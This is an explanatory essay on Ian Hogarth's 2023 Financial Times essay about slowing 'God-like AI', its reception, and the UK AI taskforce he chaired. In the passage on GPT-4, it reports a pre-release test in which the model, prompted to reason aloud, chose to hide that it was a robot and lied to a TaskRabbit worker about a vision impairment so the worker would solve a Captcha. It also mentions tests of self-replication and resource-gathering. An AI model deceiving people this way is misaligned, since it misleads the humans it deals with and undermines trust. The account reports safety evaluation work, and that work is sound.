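# Ian Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" and its reception

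## The essay and the AI race it described, to April 2023

On 12 April 2023 the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. Hogarth argued that a few private companies were competing to build machines far more intelligent than people without knowing how to control them, and that governments should step in. He owned shares in one of the companies. Two months later the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce.

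Hogarth was writing after a hectic winter for the industry. On 30 November 2022 the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns to predict text from enormous amounts of writing. OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview, and the staff don't seem to have expected much. In an account of the launch quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. OpenAI's president said ChatGPT reached a million within five days.

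A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on a simulated bar exam at around the top 10 per cent of human candidates, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI refused to disclose GPT-4's size, its hardware or the amount of computation used to train it, citing competition and safety. That refusal is decent evidence for Hogarth's picture of a race, though he didn't use it.

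The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check them. They also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Hogarth, who had signed the letter as "a valuable first step", gave the number as more than 1,800 two weeks later, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

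### Hogarth and "AI Nationalism"

By Hogarth's own account, he took a first in engineering at Cambridge, spent a year in Beijing studying Mandarin and co-founded Songkick, a service for finding concerts. He had also built an early computer-vision system that classified images of cancer biopsies (he has dated this to both 2004 and 2005). From 2014 he invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Helsing, a European defence company, and Anthropic, founded by a group of senior researchers who had left OpenAI. He often invested small sums, which Thornhill (2019), in *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth*, put at £5,000 to £10,000. Since 2018 he had also written the annual State of AI report, a free survey of the field, with another investor, Nathan Benaich. So he knew many of the people he was criticising, and he included himself among those racing to build the technology ("When I say they, I really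 mean we").

Hogarth had already described an AI race, mainly between countries, in his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He expected machine learning (software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules) to unsettle the international order. It would create vast businesses, destroy millions of jobs, change how wars are fought and eventually speed up science, which he thought might be the most destabilising effect. Governments would react by protecting their own AI companies. He listed nine measures a state could take, from research grants to nationalisation, and predicted much more use of the more severe ones. He expected the resulting arms race to hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he later defined as a computer system able to generate new scientific knowledge and do any task humans can.

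Hogarth's test case was DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it could still buy the company back. Britain was planning to spend roughly £500 million of public money on AI over several years, and he wondered what would happen if it spent something closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion. He predicted nationalism but didn't welcome it, calling it "a dangerous path". In the long run he wanted AI to become a global public good run by a non-profit world body, something like a cross between Wikipedia and the UN. But he thought it naive to expect that soon, and thought smaller countries would need a defensive "AI Patriotism" in the meantime.

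The 2023 essay keeps some of these ideas, notably the worry that competition shortens the time available and the wish for an international body without a profit motive. Much else had changed. In 2018 Hogarth held up OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step towards AI as a public good, but by 2023 he saw it as one of the two companies driving the race. When Thornhill interviewed him in 2019, he was working on what he called "the Linux of AI", after the operating system that anyone can copy and modify, whereas in 2023 he proposed a sealed facility. He gave the state a leading part throughout, but in 2018 he wanted the British government to build up its national AI industry, and by 2023 he wanted governments to restrain the leading labs.

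### From AGI to "God-like AI"

Hogarth's 2023 essay opens at a dinner that February in an AI researcher's London flat. He asked a guest who had made important contributions to the industry how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the guest replied. Hogarth asked whether the guest should be warning people. The man seemed to feel the responsibility but also to be carried along by the pace of the work. Back at home, thinking about his four-year-old, Hogarth went from shock to anger, mostly because he thought it undemocratic for a small group of companies to make decisions that might affect every life on Earth.

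One anonymous remark over dinner is weak evidence about timing. Hogarth says that the view was not universal and that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He uses the anecdote to explain why he changed his mind.

He then replaces the term AGI with "God-like AI", because "a three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity" of it. He means a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it, and he says nobody had built one yet. The new term sets a higher bar, since a machine that can do any task a human can might not be able to transform the world. The guest at dinner had answered a question about the human-level machine. Hogarth acknowledges the difference later, when he says that much of the disagreement over AI comes down to whether AGI, when it arrives, will be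 God-like or "merely 'human level'". He connects the two only in the closing lines, where he predicts that someone will eventually take humans out of the learning process and so create an AI that can improve itself without limit. Readers who accept that step will find the rest of the essay fairly compelling, but he does little to persuade others to accept it.

Hogarth's main evidence for the speed of progress is a table comparing 2012 with 2022. The computation used to train the largest model rose from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴, a factor of 100 million. The training data grew from 15 million labelled images to what he calls "the entire internet". In 2012 the best systems recognised images about as well as a human beginner and played chess at a superhuman level. By 2022, according to Hogarth, they matched or beat strong players at Go, Diplomacy and poker, passed medical and legal exams and could write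 40 per cent of a software engineer's code.

Hogarth labels the computation in FLOPS, or operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. Training compute is a total number of operations, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) count it that way in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the analysis behind his other chart. The error doesn't affect his ratio, a hundred-million-fold rise in ten years, but that ratio is on the high side. It implies a doubling every four and a half months, whereas Sevilla and colleagues, using a dataset of 123 milestone systems, found a doubling about every six months between 2010 and 2022. Doubling every six months would give a millionfold rise over the decade, which would have supported his argument nearly as well. Much of the difference probably comes from late 2015, when large companies began training models two to three orders of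 magnitude above the existing trend.

Hogarth also claims that abilities arrive in jumps, with a system suddenly behaving very differently when it is given ten times more compute or data. His example is the leap on the bar exam from the bottom 10 per cent to the top 10. OpenAI's own report confirms those scores, but it also shows that some of GPT-4's progress was predictable and that its gains were uneven. OpenAI's engineers fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the results of training runs thousands of times smaller than GPT-4's. C is training compute, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The engineers could also forecast its success on most of a set of short programming problems, but they wrote that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. The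 jump on the bar exam wasn't typical of all GPT-4's results. It scored no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination or on a school-level English literature paper, and it solved only 3 of 45 hard coding puzzles.

Hogarth also takes an example from the same report. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, test whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire resources. In one task the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a Captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment,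 and the worker solved the puzzle.

Hogarth tells the story accurately and presents it as a sign that powerful models were beginning to show "power-seeking" and to deceive people. It is a fair example of deception, but he leaves out the centre's main result on power-seeking, which was that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves, gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. That result was preliminary because the testers never had the final model and could not retrain the versions they had.

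### Why the labs were racing

Hogarth describes the race as a contest between DeepMind and OpenAI, "something like the Jobs vs Gates of our time". Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build a system vastly more intelligent than any human. OpenAI's founders, who included Musk, Ilya Sutskever and its later chief executive Sam Altman, set it up in 2015 as a non-profit competitor, and it became for-profit in 2019. Hogarth argues that the people in charge of both companies knew the danger. In 2011 Legg ranked AI as the century's number one risk, ahead of an engineered pathogen, and early in 2023 Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

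Hogarth says they carried on for three reasons. They sincerely believed that success would be hugely good for humanity, they had persuaded themselves that everyone would be better off if their own organisation was in control, and they wanted a place in history. To illustrate the last motive, he quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "glitter" of nuclear weapons and recalls Altman paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb, as saying that technology happens because it is possible.

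Hogarth drew these motives from public statements and from his own conversations with industry leaders, which readers can't check. They also can't check a claim that matters more to his case. He wrote that many of the leaders admitted privately that they had no way yet to slow down and coordinate, and that they would "sincerely welcome governments stepping in". If he was right, regulation would solve a problem the labs could not solve by themselves, but if he was wrong, he was asking governments to take on some of the best-funded companies in the world.

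Investment also encouraged the race. In 2012 DeepMind, then the only AGI start-up, received $23 million. Hogarth counts at least eight such organisations that raised $20 billion between them in 2023. As an investor, he had struggled to interest colleagues in safety research, because venture capital paid more for new capabilities than for research into how the systems worked.

The essay treats states, Hogarth's main subject in 2018, as a further pressure. Hogarth notes that a system able to write excellent software could also write cyber weapons, and that in 2020 an AI consistently beat an experienced American military pilot in simulated dogfights. Western researchers often told him that they had to stay ahead in case China built AGI first. He thinks this is unlikely because the Communist party would not let a Chinese company build something that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping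 or upset social stability, and because American and allied sanctions on advanced chips make it hard for China to overtake DeepMind or OpenAI. He gives this argument only a paragraph, although his plan depends heavily on it, since slowing the Western labs loses most of its appeal if China would then take the lead. His first reason is a guess about the party's priorities, and the second holds only as long as the sanctions work.

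### Alignment, and the harms already here

The labs' answer to the danger was alignment, research meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hogarth calls it "essentially an unsolved research problem". Programmers know how ordinary software turns inputs into outputs, but with large AI models, he says, "we don't really program them — we grow them". Developers had taught GPT-4 to refuse requests for advice on self-harm, but Hogarth considers such work mostly cosmetic because determined testers kept finding ways around it.

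He draws a comparison with the first test of a nuclear weapon, in 1945. Some physicists had wondered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nuclear physics was mature enough for Emil Konopinski and others to calculate that this was almost impossible, but nobody could do an equivalent calculation for a large language model in 2023.

Hogarth also thought far too few people were working on alignment. He reports fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the core AGI labs in 2021, making up about 2 per cent of staff at DeepMind, 7 per cent at OpenAI and 42 per cent at Anthropic. The numbers come from his and Benaich's research for State of AI (2021), which uses a slightly different definition: it covers seven leading organisations, including academic labs, and counts only long-term alignment work, not safety research on nearer problems. The count was also out of date.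 Six months before the essay appeared, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) had estimated that large AI labs had 300 safety researchers, which was still a tiny group. The 2022 report may have used a looser definition, but it compared the two figures directly, and it is odd that Hogarth went back to the older one.

Hogarth sees "two paths to disaster". One could quickly affect all life on Earth, and he illustrates it with a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The UN asks an AGI to reverse ocean acidification, specifying that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The AGI develops a catalyst that meets every requirement, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The other path was already harming individuals. A Belgian man had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, users of the companion app Replika had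 grieved when the company altered its software, and cloned voices and faces were making fraud easier.

Researchers were arguing bitterly over which AI risks deserved attention, and the pause letter had made the argument worse. Some of its signatures were fake, and some researchers whose work the organisers had cited said they disagreed with it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, dismissed existential risk as hype that helps companies attract capital, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Even the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were divided. Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, Yann LeCun mocked it, and Geoffrey Hinton was somewhere in between.

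Hogarth argued that present and future harms overlap and that an industry spending billions could afford to address both at once. He found some support in a recent talk by Gebru, who had said that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe and that people should build "well-scoped, well-defined systems instead". Many alignment researchers held a similar view. The dispute remained, however, because Gebru's institute objected to the talk of God-like machines itself, and Hogarth had used the term "God-like AI" in his title.

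### What he wanted done

Hogarth bases his long-term proposals on an analogy with biology. Governments put "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, under strict international rules, and have at times halted it after laboratory accidents. They are more permissive with new drugs, which a regulator such as the American FDA approves after a series of clinical trials. Hogarth would regulate God-like AI like gain-of-function research and narrowly useful AI like new drugs.

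He pushes this further in a thought experiment he calls the Island. Experts who wanted to build God-like AI would have to do it inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal. Companies could sell such a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. By his own account of alignment, nobody knew how to prove that, so the condition amounts to a ban of unknown length. He also never says where narrow AI ends and the God-like kind begins. GPT-4, which could sit a law exam and write code but was not a superintelligence, fits neither category well. The pause letter's proposal was cruder, but it did specify which systems it covered.

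Hogarth cites Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, as evidence that governments can take the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research. Cern has been an intergovernmental organisation for almost 70 years. Towards the end of the essay, he says he would support "significant regulation" and a practical plan to turn the AI companies into a Cern-like organisation. This proposal resembles his 2018 hope of making DeepMind an international non-profit, but it also covers DeepMind's rivals.

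He also had requests that people could act on straight away:

- Governments should take control by regulating access to frontier hardware, the advanced chips that the largest models need, and should do it during 2023. Many major labs were waiting for new chips so that they could start on models of GPT-5 scale, and he expected models trained in 2024 to use as much as 100 times the compute of the largest existing ones.
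- People in government should hold hearings and ask AI leaders, under oath, when they expected to build God-like AI. They should demand a complete record of the security issues found in testing current models, evidence that the labs understood how their systems worked, and a statement of how confident they were of achieving alignment. Independent experts should cross-examine the labs.
- Staff at the major labs should put the same questions to their own leaders.
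- The labs should coordinate more closely or even merge. OpenAI's charter already expressed a willingness to "merge and assist", and Hogarth thought the time had come.

The hardware proposal is the only one with a deadline and also the least detailed. Hogarth doesn't say which chips governments should control or what a lab would have to show to get them. The proposal for hearings is the most detailed, and hearings would have been by far the easiest to arrange.

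Hogarth expected the race to continue, and thought it would probably take "a major misuse event — a catastrophe" to wake up the public and governments. His younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, had died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family hoped for a new treatment, and he wrote that he understood why people wanted to believe in a machine that could cure cancer. He said he would keep investing in start-ups that worked on safety or built narrowly useful AI, and would stop funding those that added to the race. He considered Anthropic, with its 42 per cent, "locked in the same race" as the others. He wrote that he had grappled with being a small shareholder there, but did not say that he would sell.

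## How readers responded before and after Hogarth's appointment

Readers liked the essay partly because of who had written it. Two days after it appeared, Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, praised Hogarth for combining expertise with a "frank and unexpectedly personal perspective". TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), a profile from that September, called the essay viral. Effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of research on AI risk, also shared it. One wrote that Hogarth got a lot right and noted how much space he gave to alignment, and another linked to the essay in the movement's April newsletter. Most of these people probably agreed with him already, so their praise is weak evidence of how many minds he changed.

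The Financial Times soon returned to the essay in a column by the founder of Sifted, a site about European start-ups that the paper backs. *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* begins with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1964 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The columnist then turned to what policymakers should do, and repeated Hogarth's call to question the heads of the labs under oath. The columnist also thought an international agency modelled on Cern was "a smart idea", but found it hard to imagine anyone creating one quickly.

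This idea was milder than Hogarth's. He wanted to transform the existing companies into a Cern-like organisation, whereas the columnist described a new agency that would research AGI and so "nullify" the race. A new agency would do that only if the companies stopped racing, and the columnist didn't explain who would make them stop. The columnist also didn't mention Hogarth's most urgent request, that governments control access to advanced chips during 2023.

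### Hype, distraction, China and money

Few critics replied to Hogarth directly. Most people who objected to ideas like his criticised the pause letter, the government's later AI summit or talk of extinction in general. The blogger kai1527427, who had invested in a single AI start-up, did reply to him in a post called *Artificial Intelligence*. It was written about a month after the essay but published only two years later, so it can't have influenced anybody in 2023.

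The blogger was alarmed that Hogarth used the phrase "God-like AI" seriously rather than to mock megalomaniac researchers. The blogger thought that religious people would walk away from a debate held in those terms and that superstitious people would start a witch-hunt. Hogarth treated the date of AGI as the important question, but the blogger said that more than a few experts still doubted anyone could build it.

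Timnit Gebru's institute had already made the harsher charge that companies use existential risk as hype to attract money, and Hogarth himself reported it. People still make this charge. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, autumn 2026), Ball calls AI extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed.

This isn't a very convincing account of Hogarth's essay. He wanted governments to restrict the companies' access to chips, cross-examine their leaders and take the profit motive out of their work, which would be an odd way to promote them. Hogarth also warned readers against overrating the technology. He cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks on mistaking "performance for competence", and a 2021 paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others on how language models can mislead people into finding meaning in synthetic text. And even if companies profit from frightening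 people, the danger could still be real.

A better version of the complaint is that strict rules might protect the leading companies. On Hogarth's imagined Island, anyone allowed inside would have no legal competitors. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warned of "regulatory capture" when he and Hogarth appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that September. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he also said that leaving large technology companies in control would amount to "autocracy by the back door". Hogarth partly agreed. He told the peers that closed models such as GPT-4 were opaque and could make the rich richer, and that he had "real scar tissue around monopolies" after suing Ticketmaster while he ran his start-up. But he was wary of open models too, because nobody can recall a model once people have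 downloaded it. He was still impressed by the technology, and when a peer asked whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, he chose underhyped.

The idea that extinction talk distracts people from present harms also came up first in the row over the pause letter, which had cited a 2021 paper known as *Stochastic Parrots*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, replied that the harms were "real and present" and came from the people and corporations deploying automated systems. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the statement supported several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four listed authors, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts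 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and Hogarth's category of God-like AI is vaguer still.

All of this came before Hogarth's essay, and his answer was that an industry spending billions could afford to deal with both kinds of harm. He seems to have been right about the money. Lawrence told the Lords committee that the government was investing £30 million in a hub for responsible AI while it was announcing an AI safety summit. But he mentioned this because he was baffled that the media had taken so little notice of such existing work. Hogarth had no answer to the problem that attention was harder to divide than money.

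Two peers addressed the distraction argument in a Lords debate on 24 July, without discussing Hogarth's essay. Baroness Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, made the argument more generally, warning against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from current opportunities and risks (Hansard, 2023). In the same speech she worried about "overmighty tech firms releasing technologies they cannot control", a concern close to Hogarth's own. Lord Ravensdale, who opened the debate, gave a stronger reply to the distraction argument than Hogarth had. He borrowed it from the economist Martin Weitzman, who had argued that the small chance of a terrible outcome justified heavy spending on climate change, and he wanted Britain to treat superintelligence the same way. This reasoning can hold even if extinction is unlikely, but only if the spending would reduce the risk,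 and in 2023 hardly anyone could show that it would.

The blogger also objected on legal grounds to the story of an AI that uses up the atmosphere's oxygen while treating the oceans. The blogger argued that whoever connected the AI to the chemical machinery would be responsible, and that talk of God-like powers would help guilty people "pass the buck" to a machine. This reasoning is sensible for a driverless car that kills somebody, but much less useful for a disaster that leaves no courts to hold anyone responsible.

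Researchers in the United States and Europe had told Hogarth they feared that any slowdown would let a Chinese lab build AGI first. His critics added little to this objection. Hogarth answered that the Communist party would not allow a machine more powerful than Xi Jinping. The blogger called this answer a "sad anticlimax" and joked that Xi must think himself God, but did not argue that China would win the race. Hogarth's other point, about American sanctions on chips, is a better defence of his plan.

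That defence depends on other labs staying well behind, and by September Hogarth was describing how quickly they were catching up. He told the Lords committee that GPT-3 had once been the only model of its size and that there were now more than 100. He expected about ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by mid-2024. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases open models, added that Abu Dhabi's government had just funded a model that rivalled GPT-3.5. Some of the followers were building on models that the leaders had released, and would presumably slow down too if the leaders paused. Even so, a long pause in a few Western labs looks riskier if a new competitor can reach last year's standard that easily.

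Hogarth's investments were easier to criticise. The blogger listed his 50 start-ups and his stake in Anthropic, noted that Songkick and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both come through the same start-up programme, Y Combinator, and concluded: "Expect the advocates of regulation to be among the winners." Hogarth had told readers about the Anthropic shares, and his most radical proposal, turning the company into something like Cern, would presumably have left its shareholders with little. But he did have a conflict of interest, because milder regulation might well have favoured a company that already invested so heavily in alignment.

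### The appointment and its terms

The conflict became more serious on 18 June 2023, when the British government made Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is an AI system that is trained on a huge amount of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said that he would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. He had an initial £100 million, which the government had committed in April. Ministers wanted the Taskforce to follow the model of the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, with enough delegated authority to make decisions quickly, and to carry out safety research before the first global AI safety summit later that year. Officials introduced Hogarth as an entrepreneur, an investor and co-author of the State of AI report, but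 didn't mention the essay.

Hogarth announced his appointment on Twitter. In a post that Tech Monitor reproduced, he promised to explain why he had taken the job and how readers could help. He asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch, and told them he had £100 million to spend on AI safety and a summit to prepare for. In the essay he had complained that hardly anyone worked on alignment, and now he could hire people to work on safety. He told TIME that some researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service and were taking real pay cuts. He sounded less relaxed when he told the Lords committee about candidates who could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector.

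Hogarth took no salary and kept his job at Plural, his venture capital fund. He agreed to "a series of mitigations". The one example the government published was that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. This plainly covered his holding in Anthropic. In his April essay, he had written only that he had grappled with being a shareholder.

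Hogarth told the Lords committee that he and Sarah Munby, the most senior civil servant in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had gone through every investment he had made. He said selling had been "reasonably expensive" and there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job. Baroness Stowell suggested that, for his own protection, the department publish what it had done. He said he would welcome the scrutiny.

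She wrote to the department (DSIT) ten days later. It replied with a summary of its approach but would not release the statement that Munby and Hogarth had signed, because it was commercially sensitive. Outsiders knew the general rule but couldn't check the sales. They also had to guess how the rule applied to Plural, since the published example covered only personal holdings. A later UK government register of his interests lists him as a general partner at Plural and a director of several companies, including Unitary, which makes software for moderating online content. None of this suggests that he broke the agreement. But the department was asking the public to take a lot on trust, and Hogarth himself had complained about companies making important decisions in private.

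The technology industry was mostly pleased with the appointment. In UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce*, James Clough of the London start-up Robin AI called Hogarth a "great choice for chair" who understood the technology. Ed Stacey, an investor at IQ Capital, was "cautiously supportive" but feared that the Taskforce might certify AI models as opaquely as regulators certify drugs, which would hold back innovation. Hogarth's essay had recommended regulating narrow AI like drugs, although Stacey didn't say whether he had read it.

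### A sign of seriousness, or of capture

The appointment gave people who worried about AI catastrophe a new reason to read the essay. Effective altruists shared the news that its author now chaired the Taskforce, and one noted that he seemed to take existential risk seriously. Journalists also searched his earlier work for clues. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* found a prediction in the 2022 State of AI report that investors would put more than $100 million into alignment organisations in 2023.

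They were right that the government had changed its mind. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) pointed out that the National AI Strategy of 2021 had dealt with existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, later accepted in evidence recorded by UK Parliament that the emphasis had moved towards safety after the government published its AI white paper in 2023. Hogarth's appointment confirmed the new direction but can't have started it, because by then Sunak had already announced the summit and the government had committed the £100 million.

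Others thought a small group was taking over Sunak's AI plans. In September 2023 Politico ran a story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on them. The following month *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaigning journalists at The Citizens, described the Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest", and Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) brought its findings to a wider audience. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Taskforce, had run an alignment team at OpenAI. David Krueger, one of its researchers, had received more than $2 million from funders linked to effective altruism. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of its advisory board, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

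Critics focused more on Hogarth's colleagues than on Hogarth. The Citizens quoted the government's rule on his conflicts of interest and asked why the public had heard nothing similar about theirs. It was a fair question, and Byline Times got no answer when it asked the department how its conflicts policy worked in practice. The claim that these ties explained the government's priorities is weaker. Private companies had built nearly all the most advanced models, so almost anyone who understood them well would have had some connection to the industry or its funders. The concern persisted into 2026, when Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a government research agency, after a row over his appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. A parliamentary committee asked in UK Parliament's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* whether the rules on conflicts were strict enough.

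Spiked, a magazine hostile to most talk of catastrophe, blamed ideology more than business. In December 2023, it wrote that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and described politicians as unwitting recruits to an elite cult.

The broadest protest concerned the summit. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, told Sunak in an open letter that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes their examples, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers unfairly profiled because of their identity or postcode. They objected to the summit's guest list and agenda, and their complaint did not depend on anything Hogarth had written. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, acknowledged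 the criticism of the summit's "narrow cast list" but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

Hogarth had faced a similar complaint at the Lords committee. Baroness Harding said that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Lawrence, who had advised the government for seven years, was "a little annoyed" to hear that it lacked expertise. Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for only 11 weeks, and pointed out that the board included a practising family doctor. He said more members would follow, but he had chosen to begin with national security.

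## How far the Taskforce followed the essay in 2023

The British government announced its taskforce in March 2023, before Hogarth's essay appeared, in a review of defence and foreign policy. Experts from government and industry would "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models" and keep Britain at the forefront of the technology. The government wasn't planning to slow development, and the passage announcing the taskforce doesn't mention safety. Tech Monitor noted growing calls for a national language model that could compete with OpenAI's. In February, Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, had told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and might lose out to the big technology companies and possibly China. Hogarth would probably have liked this plan in 2018, when he wanted Britain to build up its own AI industry.

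The idea that the state should test AI models was also already circulating. The AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers, had sent them a memo on large language models in December 2022. Neil Lawrence, who later gave evidence beside Hogarth in the Lords, led a follow-up the next April. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023) listed seven capabilities that Britain needed. The first was to run a "proving ground" for rigorous tests of foundation models before anyone deployed them. Other aims included raising productivity and helping public services adopt AI. The paper's list of harms included biased or false answers, lost jobs and monopoly, but not an AI that escapes human control.

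On 24 April, twelve days after the essay, ministers gave the Taskforce its first £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would go into infrastructure for foundation models and into buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Officials cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised that the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, but her reason was that people and businesses would then adopt AI with confidence. There was no visible sign by then that Hogarth had changed any minds in Downing Street.

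### The turn towards safety

The government's emphasis changed over the next seven weeks. In May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The mention of existential threats was new enough that Silicon UK put it in a headline, *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*. On 30 May many researchers and lab leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

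Early in June, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, Sunak announced a summit at which countries, companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks. City AM's *Sunak in DC* reported the news alongside the comparison with nuclear war. On 12 June, in the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak said that with the Taskforce's £100 million "we're dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". Ministers had set aside the same £100 million in April, mostly for infrastructure and procurement. Sunak also announced that the three labs would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models.

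Hogarth got the job six days later, so he inherited the safety budget, the summit and the labs' promise. His essay came out about six weeks before the government's turn to safety and could have contributed to it. But so could the pause letter, Hinton and the extinction statement, and Sunak credited "the very pioneers of AI", which describes Hinton much better than Hogarth, an investor. The essay seems more likely to have helped Hogarth get the job than to have changed the policy, since a government newly worried about safety would want a chair who had written about it. Even that is a guess, because none of these announcements mentions the essay.

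### What the Taskforce built

Hogarth's first task was to hire people. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September, he wrote that when he started, his department of roughly 1,500 civil servants had just one frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had interrupted a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later the team had 50 years of combined experience. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that this was shared among ten people, and that he had so far spent the money mainly on recruiting them. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, became research director while keeping his university post.

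By 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second report, the total was 150 years of experience. Recruits included Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of AGI, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing models for social harms. Years of experience are an odd measure of progress, since one professor can count for as much as several younger researchers, and they don't measure how much research anybody did. Still, the growth was quick for a government department that couldn't match private salaries. By the following May, the Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute (2024), had more than 30 technical researchers.

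Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sat on the advisory board with Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. Hogarth wanted to connect people who understood AI models with officials who had spent their careers on cyberattacks and biological weapons. He said that until then, private companies had been trying to work out the national security implications of their software by themselves.

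The Taskforce also relied heavily on outside organisations, and had 11 partners by the end of October. They included Gryphon Scientific; Trail of Bits, which worked on cybersecurity; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which helped design tests of social effects. Another partner, ARC Evals, specialised in testing whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. It came out of the Alignment Research Center, whose test of GPT-4 was the source of Hogarth's story about the Captcha.

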